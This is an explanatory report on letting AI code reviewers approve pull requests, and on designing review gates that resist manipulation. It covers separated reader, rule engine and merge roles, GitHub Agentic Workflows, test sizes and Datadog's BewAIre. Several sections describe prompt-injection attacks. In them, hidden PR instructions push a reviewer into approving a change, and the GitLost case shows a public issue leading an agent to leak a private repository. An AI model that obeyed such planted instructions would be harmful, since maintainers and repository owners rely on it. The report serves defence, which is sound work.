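CodeRabbit did worst when the evidence lay outside the files the pull request changed. It named the vulnerability in 16 of the 24 cases that a reader could settle from the changed files alone, and in none of the seven that required other files. Access to those other files may not be enough. The researchers let OpenAI's Codex search the whole repository in three cases where the proof was in similar code not directly connected to the change. Codex blocked the change in four of six runs but never named the vulnerability.

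An AI reviewer can also describe a vulnerability correctly without blocking the change. The researchers built their own reviewer, PRGuard, and tested it on 37 pull requests that removed a security protection. Running on GPT-5.5, it described the right vulnerability every time but blocked only 26 of the changes. A maintainer who looked only at the verdict would have missed the correct warnings on the other 11.

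PRGuard, running on a DeepSeek model, named 22 of the 31 vulnerabilities, compared with CodeRabbit's 16. That comparison is biased towards PRGuard, because another version of the tool had originally found the 12 production vulnerabilities. This selection matters less for the gap between how often CodeRabbit blocked a change and how often it named the vulnerability. In the other 19 cases, it blocked 14 changes and named the vulnerability in 12.

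### How good is the human review it replaces?

Relying on an AI approval makes little difference if the person would not have read the code carefully anyway, and many reviewers are overloaded. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 35% of developers said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. Since AI-assisted coding arrived, this had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%. One interviewee said of code authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Even with time to concentrate, the unaided developers in the 2024 experiment found only half of the problems planted in programs of at most a few hundred lines.

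*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. Review was more common in the open-source AI research projects studied in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), where someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written pull requests, though this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Human comments per thousand lines of code declined, which suggests that reviewers were paying less attention.

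AI reviewers can also find flaws that people overlook. A developer interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) gave the example of a race condition, a timing-dependent bug that a person is unlikely to notice in a three-minute review. PRGuard provides stronger evidence. Chen and colleagues used it to review about 80 past pull requests from widely used projects, and it blocked 19. The researchers confirmed 14 of the problems in the source code and produced working exploits for 12. All 12 vulnerabilities had got past whatever checks the projects used, including one that let anyone who registered on a website take over its host account. The researchers had picked promising candidates, so the result does not show how many vulnerabilities the tool would miss in everyday use.

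In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% of the developers asked said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse, while 68% said it had made them faster and 11% slower. Yet developers who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. The tools may still save time, since overloaded developers may be the most likely to adopt them, but there is no sign that they have removed the overload.

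Whether a team gains from requiring AI approval therefore depends on how well its people review now and what kind of harm it expects. Suppose overloaded reviewers approve 80% of harmful changes when they work alone. If an AI that passes 20% of them must approve first, at most 20% can merge, even if the reviewers stop reading the code. But if an attacker can get 90% past the AI and nobody reads the code, 90% merge, which is worse than the 80% that the reviewers let through alone.

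## Separating the reader, the judge and the power to merge

An AI reviewer has to read the contractor's text, but a model that has read it should not be able to approve the contractor's change. A team can meet both requirements by splitting the gate into four parts. The reader, the only part that is an AI system, examines the pull request with read-only access and no secrets. A format check turns its output into a short finding. A rule engine combines the finding with facts that the contractor cannot write, and a merge service holds the only credential that can change the main branch.

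| Part | What it receives | What it may emit | Failure it limits | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | The diff, PR text, code comments and other files, with review instructions from main | A draft finding, and an explanation for people | Redirection, because the reader has no secrets to steal and cannot change anything | Wrong findings of every kind |
| Format check | The reader's output | A finding in the fixed format, or an error | Redirection, because it discards anything that is not a finding | A false finding in the right format |
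| Rule engine | The finding, changed paths, account names, test results and people's approvals | Merge, block or send to a person | Too much authority for the AI's verdict | A harmful change that meets every rule |
| Merge service | The rule engine's decision and the exact commit it covers | A merge of that commit | Too much authority, because nothing else can merge | A harmful commit that the rule engine accepted |

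### What the reader may emit

Microsoft (2026) lists file-reading tools, along with secrets and outside communication, as dangers in an AI workflow that reads untrusted text. A code reviewer needs file-reading tools, so the team also has to keep files the reader doesn't need off the machine.

A finding for the invoice service could have three fields:

- the result, which is "problem found", "no problem found" or "could not tell"
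- the kind of problem, chosen from a fixed list
- the file and line.

A good reader would report a path traversal problem in the contractor's change, at the line that checks the name too early. The format check can confirm that this line is in the diff, but not that the problem is real. If the reader cannot find the function that works out file locations, for example, it can return "could not tell" instead of guessing.

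People also need an explanation, which the team can post as an ordinary comment after removing links and images. The rule engine never reads the comment, so persuasive wording cannot affect the rules directly, although it can still influence a colleague.

The fixed format also limits how much a redirected reader can leak. Three results and 20 kinds of problem give 60 combinations, so those two fields carry at most log₂ 60 ≈ 5.9 bits per review. A random 40-character alphanumeric token contains about 238 bits, so leaking it through these fields would take about 40 reviews, whereas a free-text explanation could carry the whole token in one comment. Secrets still need to be kept away from the reader, because the fixed format slows a leak but doesn't prevent it.

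### The dual-model pattern and CaMeL

Separating reading from acting has a precedent in research on AI assistants. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed using two language models. A privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

Ordinary software passes information between the quarantined model and the privileged model. Suppose a user wants to send a message to an address that appears in a document. The quarantined model extracts the address, and the software stores it under a name such as VAR. The privileged model then issues a command to send the message to VAR. It never receives the contents of VAR, so an instruction hidden in the document cannot reach it.

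The pattern protects the plan but not the values that go into it. If text in the document causes the quarantined model to return the attacker's address, the software follows the privileged model's plan and sends the message there.

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, addresses this gap. Willison explains that it converts the user's command into steps in a Python-like language, then checks the data entering and leaving each step. In his example, a user asks for Bob to be sent the document he requested at the last meeting. Even a correct plan to look up the document and Bob's address in the meeting notes could go wrong if somebody had planted a false address there. CaMeL checks whether the document may go to that recipient before sending it. The name stands for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", and capabilities are the kind of permission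 that Hardy recommended for the Tymshare compiler.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six such patterns, including Willison's. It classes CaMeL as an example of another, in which a model writes a complete program before any untrusted data arrives. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

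One of their examples closely resembles the separated design. An agent has to find this month's invoices in a folder and email them to the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and returns only yes or no, depending on whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file can make the model reading it return yes, but it cannot make the agent send other files. The attacker gains little, because putting a real invoice in the folder would have had the same effect.

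Code review needs no privileged model, because the steps are the same for every pull request and ordinary software can carry them out. But a false yes-or-no answer is much more valuable to an attacker here than in the invoice search, where it adds one file to an email. A false "no problem found" may be all the contractor wants.

Hiding the value behind a name does not help either, because software can pass on an address without reading it but must read a verdict to act on it. If "no problem found" can trigger a merge, so can the contractor's text, which breaks the principle. The team can still follow the principle by letting the finding block a merge but never replace an approval.

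### What the patterns cost

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe how each pattern makes an agent less useful, but they do not measure the loss. In the safest design they consider for a coding agent, a quarantined model converts outside documentation into a strict list of functions, for example with names of at most 30 characters. An injected instruction is unlikely to survive the conversion, but the agent loses the explanations and examples that would have helped it use the functions.

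A code reviewer could not work from such a summary, because the flaw in the path check is in the order of two steps. The reader in the separated design therefore sees the full code and can still be manipulated, so the design restricts what happens to the reader's output.

An agent failed one of its five ordinary tasks when Isbarov and colleagues tested it with three defences combined, which gives some idea of how much the separated design might interfere with ordinary work. But the test was small and used a different design, so it doesn't show how well the separated design would do.

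The team also has more software to build and maintain. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* warned that the pattern would probably bring "a great deal more implementation complexity and a degraded user experience". The team can avoid some of that complexity in code review, because GitHub already provides a rule engine and the plan never changes. The main inconvenience is likely to be waiting for a person whenever the reader returns "could not tell" or the format check reports an error.

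### Facts the author cannot write

The rule engine should get its facts from systems that the contractor does not control. GitHub can supply the author's account name, the list of changed files and the approvals. If the contractor writes in the description that a colleague has approved the change, the rule engine ignores this and checks GitHub for the approval.

Test results are harder to trust because the tests run the contractor's code, and the contractor may be able to edit the tests or the file that starts them. GitLab, another code-hosting platform, has rules that can require approval depending on security scan results. By default, it requires approval if it cannot evaluate a rule, according to GitLab's *Merge request approval policies*. It also requires approval if any specified scanner has produced no report, so an attacker cannot avoid approval by making the scanner crash.

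An older version of GitLab's documentation says that these policies do not check whether scan results are authentic. If the contractor can change the job that writes the report, they may be able to forge a clean one. The team should define that job on the protected branch and run it where the contractor's code cannot overwrite the result.

For the invoice service, the rule could be:

merge = tests pass AND reader finds no problem AND another person approves

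The rule engine merges a change only if the reader passes it and it meets the other two conditions. Even if the contractor controlled the reader completely, they could not use it to merge a change that failed either of the other conditions. The remaining danger is that the reader's finding makes the other person less careful.

Replacing the second AND with OR removes this protection, because the contractor then needs to fool only the reader or only the person. A repository that requires one approval and accepts Copilot's is using the OR version, even if the administrator doesn't realize it.

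### Instructions from the protected branch

Isbarov and colleagues showed that an instruction file on the contractor's branch can redirect the reader. The software that starts the reader can prevent this by loading instructions from the main branch and passing the contractor's versions as files to review. If a pull request changes the instructions, the reader reviews it under the old ones, and the new ones apply only after the merge.

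The same precaution applies to the workflow file that starts the reader and to the rule engine's rules. Otherwise, the contractor could change the gate without changing the reader.

GitHub's pull_request_target trigger loads a trusted workflow, but it brings back the danger of running a fork's code with the main project's privileges. The glossary for GitHub's Agentic Workflows calls this a "pwn request". The reader can safely open the contractor's files as text in such a workflow, as long as nothing executes them.

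This restriction keeps the reader from running the code, which is one of the best ways to test a suspicious path check. The team can run it instead on a separate, temporary machine with no credentials or network access. The reader should treat the output as more text from the contractor.

### One verdict for one commit

Git identifies each commit by a hash computed from its contents and history, so changing a single character produces a different hash. The software that starts the reader should itself record the hash and attach it to the finding, because a misled model could report the wrong one. The rule engine then ignores any finding that belongs to another commit.

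The contractor might still push new code between the rule engine's decision and the merge. To keep that code from being merged, the merge service includes the approved commit's hash in its request, and GitHub refuses if the branch's latest commit has a different hash. Aident's *Guarded GitHub Pull Request Merge*, a set of instructions for an automation product, uses this method. The product records the newest commit's hash, checks that commit's reviews and test results, and sends the same hash with its request to merge.

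The hash of the contractor's commit does not cover later changes to main. If a colleague changes the function that works out file locations after the reader has finished, the contractor's commit stays the same, but merging it produces a program that nobody has reviewed as a whole. The team can require the branch to include the latest version of main, then repeat the tests and the review on the combined code.

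### Separate accounts

The author, the reader and the merge service each need their own account. If the reader's machine also holds the merge service's token, the reader can merge even if the design doesn't allow it. If the author can act through the reviewer's account, as with the self-approving workflow, the review provides no independent check.

Separate accounts also help after an incident, because the team can see which part submitted an approval or a merge and can revoke that part's credential without shutting down the other parts. But separate accounts don't make a coding agent and a reader independent if both use the same model.

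### How GitHub's Agentic Workflows compare

GitHub has built much of this separation into Agentic Workflows, a product it launched in 2026 for running AI agents inside GitHub Actions. Teams use it for tasks such as sorting issues, fixing documentation and reviewing pull requests. A workflow's owner describes the task in a Markdown file with settings at the top, and a compiler turns the file into a GitHub Actions workflow.

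GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't and will misuse the channels it is allowed to use. In an ordinary workflow, everything on the runner shares the same level of trust, so an agent could read another program's credentials. Agentic Workflows put the agent in a container, an isolated environment on the runner, behind a firewall. A separate program adds the model's access key to the agent's requests, so the agent can use the model without seeing the key.

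Coding agents are awkward to isolate because they need compilers and other programs installed on the runner. GitHub compromises by giving the agent read-only access to the runner's files, with selected folders made to appear empty.

The agent's GitHub permissions are read-only too. To post a comment or open a pull request, it writes a request to a file. Once the agent has stopped, separate jobs with write permission carry out the requests that the workflow's owner has allowed. GitHub's *Security Architecture* says this prevents even a fully compromised agent from directly changing the repository.

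| Separated design | Agentic Workflows | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reader without secrets | Agent in a container with read-only GitHub permissions | The owner can give it access to private repositories |
| Finding in a fixed format | Structured requests for GitHub actions | Requests can include free text, such as a comment |
| Rule engine | Fixed checks on requests, plus an AI threat detector | The detector is another model that an attacker might mislead |
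| Merge service | Separate jobs with write permission | The owner can let the agent submit formal approvals |

#### Checks on the agent's requests

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, sets the order in which software checks an agent's requests. The software first checks their format and number, then removes dangerous content and unauthorized links. It also checks whether the agent may act on the repository it named. It contacts GitHub to make the change only after completing these steps.

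The draft treats the agent's choice of target as untrusted. By default, when an agent asks to merge a pull request or add a label, the software acts only on the item that started the workflow and ignores any other item number the agent supplies. A hidden instruction in the contractor's pull request therefore cannot make the agent merge a different one unless the owner has allowed the agent to choose.

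GitHub also separates the caches that workflow runs reuse, which attackers exploited in the demonstrations against Cline and Codex. The draft defines four trust levels, from "merged" down to "none", and gives each its own storage. A run can load data written at a higher level, but never data written at a lower one. Someone who compromised the runner might still tamper with the cached files.

Before any requested change takes effect, a second AI system checks for threats. It answers yes or no on whether the output shows signs of prompt injection, whether it leaks a secret and whether it contains a malicious code change. A single yes or a failure of the detector blocks every requested change, according to GitHub's *Threat Detection*.

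By default, the detector uses the same AI engine as the agent it checks, so both may miss the same flaw. The detector also reads code changes and text that an attacker may have influenced through the agent. Owners can choose another engine, add ordinary scanners or turn detection off.

#### Approvals and merges

An owner can decide whether the agent may comment on a pull request, request changes or approve it. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* recommends allowing only comments by default. If the owner allows approvals, a separate job merely submits the agent's approval, which can then count toward the merge rules. The contractor therefore doesn't need the agent to hold a write token.

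Agents can also request merges, a feature that GitHub's *Safe Outputs* labels experimental. The software blocks these merges into the default branch or any protected branch, so an agent can't use the feature to merge into the invoice service's main branch. But the agent's approval could still meet the last condition for GitHub's auto-merge.

The merge request has fields for the repository, the pull request's number, the merge method and the commit message, but none for the commit the agent reviewed. A team that uses the feature should push a new commit after the agent's review and check whether the merge still succeeds.

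The compiler can give instructions some protection. An option described in GitHub's *Frontmatter Reference* copies imported instructions into the compiled workflow and includes them in a hash, so later edits no longer match the hash. By default, pull requests from forks also cannot start these workflows, according to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*. That default would not stop the contractor, who has write access and does not need a fork.

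#### A leak without a write token

In July 2026, the security company Noma disclosed GitLost, an attack on Agentic Workflows. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. Instructions in a public issue led the agent to read a private repository and publish its contents in a public comment.

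The agent did not need a write token for the attack to work. It could read the private data and was allowed to request comments, and the separate job posted the comment as designed. A rule that checks only whether the agent may comment does not prevent this, because the problem is what the comment contains.

The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports the researchers' claim that no code fix is possible. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* places more emphasis on the combination of excessive workflow permissions and a safeguard that the attacker could persuade the agent to bypass. These accounts are compatible because, although nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore a malicious issue, an owner can deny access to private repositories to any workflow that reads public text.

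GitHub's October draft describes default limits on moving private data to public places. Owners can switch these limits off unless they use strict mode. For a code reviewer, the simplest precaution is to let the reader see only the repository under review. If that repository is public, the reader has no private code to reveal.

### The path check under three designs

The result of the contractor's pull request depends on how the team has set up the gate. In the first design, one agent reviews and merges on a machine with all its credentials. In the second, the reviewer cannot change code and has no other secrets, but it can submit the one required approval. The third is the separated design, with a rule that also requires another person's approval.

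| What happens | One agent with full credentials | Read-only reviewer whose approval counts | Separated design |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction asks for a secret | The agent can publish its credentials | The reviewer has none to publish | The reader has none to publish |
| A hidden instruction asks for approval | The agent merges the change | The contractor can merge after the approval | The reader returns "no problem found", and a person must still approve |
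| A false description convinces the reviewer | The agent merges the change | The contractor can merge after the approval | The reader returns "no problem found", and a person must still approve |
| The team asked the AI only about style | The agent merges after a correct answer about style | The correct answer counts as full approval | The answer cannot replace a person's approval |
| The contractor pushes new code after the review | The agent may merge code it has not read | The result depends on whether GitHub cancels the old approval | The merge service refuses the new commit |

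The first design allows the most damage, because a contractor who redirects the agent can use all its credentials and do far more than the path check covers.

The second design prevents most of that extra damage, but it doesn't stop the contractor from achieving the original aim, because the reviewer's only remaining power is the one the contractor needs.

Under the separated design, the hidden instruction and the false description both lead the reader to return "no problem found", which the format check accepts as a valid finding. No format check can show whether the reader examined the code and made a mistake or skipped it because the contractor told it to. Separation therefore limits the harm from a redirected reader to what a mistaken one could do.

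Separation does not make the reader better at noticing that the new code checks the name too early. GitHub acknowledges a similar limit in its draft: an agent may still produce "legitimate-seeming but contextually inappropriate content" within its permissions. Stronger models, a review that first ignores the PR text, and instructions to look for the underlying violation can all reduce misjudgements, but they do so by improving the reader's own judgement, which separation does not affect.

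The other conditions then determine whether the path check reaches main. The colleague whose approval the rule requires may spot the flaw, or may trust the AI's finding and skim the code. A test that requests a file outside the invoices folder catches this particular flaw more dependably. If the team keeps that test on the protected branch, it fails whatever the reader concluded, and the rule engine blocks the merge. If there were no such test and the rule accepted the AI's finding in place of a person's approval, the contractor's change would get through the separated design as well.

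## Choosing which changes an AI may approve, and testing the choice

A team might reasonably accept an AI approval in place of a person's for a spelling correction in the user manual, but it should not do so for the contractor's path check. The team needs a way to distinguish the two changes that the contractor cannot influence, and evidence that the AI reviewer can handle any change it is allowed to approve alone.

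### Limits based on consequences

The harm a bad approval can do depends mostly on what the change touches, and a rule engine can read much of that from the diff and GitHub's records.

The easiest way to limit which changes an AI may approve is by file path, and Copilot's settings already let administrators do this. But file names can mislead. For example, CLAUDE.md looks like documentation, but coding agents follow the instructions in it. A team that protects the file containing the path check also needs to protect the code that check relies on, such as the function that works out file locations, which may be in another file. Listing the files an AI may approve is safer than listing the files it may not, because changes to any file the team forgot then go to a person.

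Some kinds of change deserve strict treatment wherever they appear:

- A new dependency can add thousands of lines of outside code that the diff doesn't show.
- Build and workflow files may run with credentials, and an edit to them can switch off the tests that the merge rule relies on.
- In code that handles logins, permissions or file access, a one-line edit can let anyone in.

The author's standing should only make the rules stricter. The contractor has write access, and a stolen account comes with its owner's good record. *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs* (Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues) describes an attack on tj-actions/changed-files, a component for GitHub workflows. The attacker used a bot's valid access token and made the malicious commit look like the work of Renovate, a different bot. The rule engine should therefore check which account GitHub authenticated and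 ignore the author's name in the commit.

GitHub is similarly cautious with its own coding agent. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* explains that Copilot counts as an outside contributor, so workflows don't run on its pull requests until a person approves them. Administrators can now turn this requirement off.

### Why the model's own risk estimate should not set the limit

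Letting an AI reviewer approve the changes it rates as low-risk adds little protection, because whatever causes it to wrongly approve a change can also cause it to rate that change as low-risk.

Suppose the reviewer approves 20% of harmful changes and rates 20% of harmful changes as low-risk. If the two mistakes were independent, only 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of harmful changes would get through. But if the reviewer mistakes the new path check for a tidy-up, that one error can lead it to both approve the change and rate it low-risk. If the two mistakes always occur together, 20% of harmful changes get through, the same as with no limit on what the reviewer may approve.

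The rule engine can still use the model's estimate to move a change into a stricter class, but never into a more lenient one. An attacker who fools the model then gets only the treatment that the changed files would have received anyway.

Fixed rules are cruder than a good model's judgement. They will require a person to review even a corrected typo in the login code, which wastes a little time but gives an attacker nothing to exploit.

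### A policy with three classes

The following policy would suit the invoice service. Its 200-line limit is only an example, but some limit is sensible because AI reviewers do worse on very large files.

| Class | What belongs in it | What must pass | May an AI approval replace a person's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine text | Up to 200 changed lines of prose in listed documentation files, by an author with write access, with no scripts, links, commands or instructions for agents | Automatic checks of those limits, a build of the documentation, and the AI review | Yes, after the AI reviewer has passed a test for this class |
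| Ordinary code | Everything that fits neither of the other classes | Tests and static analysis defined on main, the AI review, and approval by one person other than the author | No |
| Sensitive changes | Login, permission and path-checking code, new or updated dependencies, build and workflow files, agent instructions, security tests, and the policy itself | Everything required for ordinary code, tests for past vulnerabilities, and approval by two people other than the author, including a code owner | No |

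A pull request that includes several classes of change follows the rules for the strictest one. The contractor's path check is a sensitive change, so two other people have to approve it, whatever the AI reviewer concluded. If the team forgot to list a helper function that the check depends on, a change to that function counts as an ordinary code change and still needs approval from one other person.

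This policy won't save much reviewing time, since prose is a small part of most projects. The team can save more time where ordinary software can verify a change completely. If a pull request only reformats code, for example, the rule engine can run the approved formatter on main and compare the result with the pull request. If the two match exactly, neither an AI nor a person needs to judge the change.

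The evidence does not yet support letting an AI approve ordinary code on its own. When Gong and colleagues let an attacker revise the code, it got about one in five exploitable changes past a Sonnet 5 reviewer.

### Emergencies and appeals

An outage at night may leave nobody available for a second approval, but attackers can invent urgency. In *SEVRA-BENCH*, one reviewer rejected only 10% of harmful changes when the description appealed to the suffering a delay would cause. Only a named on-call person should therefore be able to declare an emergency, regardless of what is written in the pull request.

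Restoring the last working release is usually safer than merging new code in a hurry. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, recommends reliable ways to roll back an update. It also recommends preventing unauthorized rollbacks to vulnerable versions, because an attacker could use one to undo a security fix.

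If the service needs new code, one person other than the author should approve it, even for a sensitive change. The on-call person's emergency permission should expire within hours. The missing approver should review the code the next working day, and the team should revert the change if that review doesn't happen. An AI approval should not replace the missing person's, because a team under pressure is unlikely to notice the AI's mistakes. Booth and colleagues suggest recording the reason for every exception to a security requirement and re-evaluating exceptions periodically. A team that declares an emergency every week has a problem with its policy or its staffing.

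Authors also need a way to appeal a wrong rejection. An appeal should go to a person who reads the code before reading the AI's objection or the author's reply. Rerunning the AI review until it passes would give a dishonest author unlimited attempts. If the objection was wrong, the person records why, and the team can use the case to improve the AI reviewer. The team should retest the AI reviewer after each adjustment, since an attacker could file plausible appeals to persuade the team to ignore a useful warning.

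### Can an AI be the second reviewer?

SLSA is a framework of security levels for software supply chains. At Level 4, the highest level in its *Source* track, two "trusted persons" must agree to every change to a protected branch. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organization has authorized, so an AI cannot be one of the two. The author can be, so a developer's change needs approval from one other person. If a coding agent submits the change under its own account, two people have to review it.

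SLSA lets a "trusted robot", automation that the organization authorizes to act in defined contexts, merge changes that two people have not reviewed. Its examples are bots that move code between repositories and Dependabot, which updates dependencies. The exception appears under the heading of robot contributions and seems to cover changes that the robot itself brings in, not other people's changes that an AI reviews. The definition also says that nobody may unilaterally influence the robot's identity or codebase. A pull request's author can influence an AI reviewer's verdict without changing its code, so using the exception for AI review would defeat the purpose of the two-person rule. Even if the exception applied, it would exempt the AI from that rule, not make it count as a second person.

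Level 3 of OpenSSF's *Open Source Project Security Baseline* (2026), which is for projects with a large number of regular users, requires "at least one non-author human approval" before a change to the primary branch merges. The two lower levels have no such requirement, so a small project can use AI approvals and still meet those levels. For a project with a single maintainer, an AI review may be the only review available.

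NIST lets each organization decide whether to use code review, code analysis or both. Booth and colleagues define code review as a person looking directly at the code. They define code analysis as using tools to find problems, with or without a person. By these definitions an AI review is code analysis, not code review, but an organization may decide that analysis is enough. Booth and colleagues published this version for comment in December 2025, and section *PW.7* of the earlier version contains the same distinction.

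Other guidance favours human review. The NIST draft's examples include having code owners approve changes by others and having experts check code for backdoors. In a guide to secure development pipelines, NIST (2026) also calls for "rigorous scrutiny by human actors" of AI suggestions. *P.4.1 Security code review*, part of the P-SSCRM framework for managing supply-chain risks, calls manual review by another programmer essential for finding deliberately planted vulnerabilities and treats automated tools as a useful supplement. CIS and SAFECode (2026), two security nonprofits, say AI-generated code should get the same testing and review as code written by people.

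The three-class policy is therefore compatible with the NIST draft but not with SLSA Level 4 or OpenSSF Level 3, which apply to all changes to the main branch, including corrections to the manual. A project that wants to claim either level has to require a person to approve routine text changes too.

### Building the test

Before letting the AI reviewer approve anything alone, the team should measure how often it approves harmful changes. The team rarely knows which changes in ordinary use were harmful, so it has to plant some in an isolated copy of the repository that cannot release anything to customers.

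Each test case should have the three parts that Gong and colleagues use: a harmful change, an exploit that works on it, and a genuine fix that stops the exploit. The fix is needed to test whether the reviewer can tell good code from bad, because even a useless reviewer that rejected every edit to the path check would catch all the attacks.

The test has to match the authority the team wants to give the AI. Testing it on broken path checks shows little about how well it reviews routine text, because the rule engine would never let the AI approve changes to path checks on its own. To test approval of routine text, testers should look for harmful changes that satisfy the file rules, such as a page that runs hidden code in a visitor's browser. They should also try to get the rule engine to accept code as text. Newly written cases are better than famous vulnerabilities, which may be in the model's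 training data.

The team then measures two rates:

false-approval rate = harmful cases approved ÷ harmful cases tested

false-rejection rate = harmless cases rejected ÷ harmless cases tested

If the AI returns "could not tell", the team should count the result separately, because it costs a person's time but lets nothing through.

Testers should receive the same feedback as real PR authors and be able to revise the code, the PR text and their replies for a fixed number of rounds. Letting them revise only one of these would make the reviewer look safer than it is, since Gong and colleagues' attacker did about twice as well with all three as with code alone. A case counts as one false approval if the reviewer approves, in any round, a version on which the exploit still works. The first-round result is worth reporting separately because it shows what the reviewer misses before anyone adapts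 to it.

Genuine fixes are not typical of everyday work, so the harmless cases should also include a random sample of past changes that the team believes are safe. If the false-rejection rate is around 10%, a sample of 385 changes would measure it to within about 3 percentage points.

### How many cases the test needs

A reviewer that makes no mistakes in a short test may still make many later. If its true false-approval rate is p, the probability that it approves none of n independent harmful cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

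p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Gong and colleagues tested their stricter review strategies on 33 cases. Even if a strategy had caught every attack, its true false-approval rate could have been as high as 8.7%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% requires 299 cases without a false approval.

If the team wants to allow for a mistake or two, it needs more cases:

| Upper limit at 95% confidence | Cases with no false approvals | Cases with one | Cases with two |
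|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The team must decide how many cases to test and how many mistakes to allow before it starts. If it adds cases after every failure until the result looks acceptable, the 95% no longer holds.

A good reviewer can fail this test. A reviewer with an actual false-approval rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a mistake (0.995²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.22). At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A team that wants good reviewers to pass more often should plan for the larger tests.

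The 159 vulnerabilities that Gong and colleagues collected are too few to show a false approval rate below 1%. Even with no false approvals, the upper limit would be 1.9%. Testing 299 cases would cost only about $790 in model fees, at the per-case price of the researchers' attack with full feedback. The larger obstacle would be finding 299 different flaws and writing a working exploit for each.

Reviewing the same cases repeatedly does not make up for having too few of them. Suppose a team reviews each of 33 cases ten times. It has 330 verdicts but still only 33 flaws, and if the reviewer always gives the same verdict on the same flaw, the 297 repeat reviews add nothing. Isbarov and colleagues saw this pattern on GitHub, where five runs of an attack always gave the same result. Rewording the description of one flaw similarly adds little.

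Repeats do answer a different question, which is how often the verdict on one case changes by chance.

The formula accounts only for sampling error. If attackers think of something the testers didn't, the real rate can exceed the calculated limit, however many cases the team used.

### What Datadog measured

Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, has published figures from BewAIre, an AI system that looks for malicious pull requests. It built BewAIre to cope with nearly 10,000 pull requests a week. The model receives the diff and details such as the author and type of repository, then labels the change benign or malicious. If it labels a change malicious, it explains why, and the security team receives an alert. BewAIre does not approve changes, and Datadog says it works from pull requests merged to the default branch.

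The first prototypes raised false alarms on more than 10% of harmless changes, which at Datadog's volume would mean roughly 1,000 alerts a week. Over six months, Lamb and colleagues reduced the rate to below 0.03%, or about three a week, by improving the prompt and the test data and by excluding patterns they considered safe. Such exclusions need care, because an attacker who learns of one can try to make harmful code fit it.

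BewAIre also ran in shadow mode for several months while the security team judged every alert. Datadog's own attack specialists tried to fool it with prompt injection and deception. Shadow mode works well for counting false alarms but is much less reliable for counting missed attacks, because nobody investigates a change that raises no alert.

The best evidence on missed attacks comes from a labelled set of hundreds of real and simulated changes, on which Lamb and colleagues report accuracy above 99.3% and balanced accuracy above 93.5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of malicious changes flagged and the share of benign changes cleared. If BewAIre cleared every benign change, a balanced accuracy of 93.5% would mean that it flagged 87% of the malicious ones and missed 13%. Ordinary accuracy can be so much higher only because most of the changes were benign. The two figures together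 suggest that no more than about 5% were malicious, or a few dozen changes at most.

BewAIre flagged every malicious commit linked to the known npm package compromises in Datadog's collection. Datadog, which offers the feature to customers, reported these results itself and does not give a success rate for its attack specialists.

Missing up to 13% of attacks is acceptable for an alarm that runs in addition to human review, provided people don't become careless because of it. The same miss rate would be poor for an AI that approves changes alone, because every missed attack could then reach the product.

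### Logs, retests and withdrawal

After an incident, the team has to be able to reconstruct why a change merged. For every AI review, it should log:

- the exact commit, and the versions of the model, instructions and tools
- the files and outside text that the AI received, with secrets removed
- the finding, the class of change and the facts that the rule engine used
- every earlier attempt, appeal, override and emergency permission.

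Neither the author nor the AI reviewer should be able to edit these records. SLSA recommends keeping the discussion of a change permanently once the change is accepted, to help later investigations.

A test result applies only to the reviewer that the team tested. The team needs a new test whenever it changes the model, prompt, tools or sources of text, or adds to the class of changes that the AI may approve. Even small prompt edits need one, because prompt changes gave Datadog double-digit gains in accuracy over several versions, and a change that helps against one kind of attack could hurt against another. The rule engine can enforce this by accepting an AI approval only from the combination of versions that passed and sending anything else to a person.

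Some vendors may update a hosted model without changing its version number, but a short weekly test can reveal a large decline. If the false-approval rate rises to 10%, a set of 29 harmful cases has a 95% chance of exposing at least one mistake. If it rises only to 2%, the chance is 44%, so the weekly test cannot replace the full one. The team also needs fresh cases from time to time, because it will gradually adjust the reviewer to the old ones. Datadog adds examples to its collection every week.

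The team should withdraw the AI's authority to approve changes as soon as it confirms that the AI approved an exploitable change, that someone outside the team controlled the AI's instructions, or that the AI's account did something it had no permission to do. The team should also do so when a retest fails or is overdue. One confirmed false approval is enough, because the team cannot know how many others it has missed. During the investigation, a person should review new changes to routine text and recheck those the AI has approved since it last passed a test.
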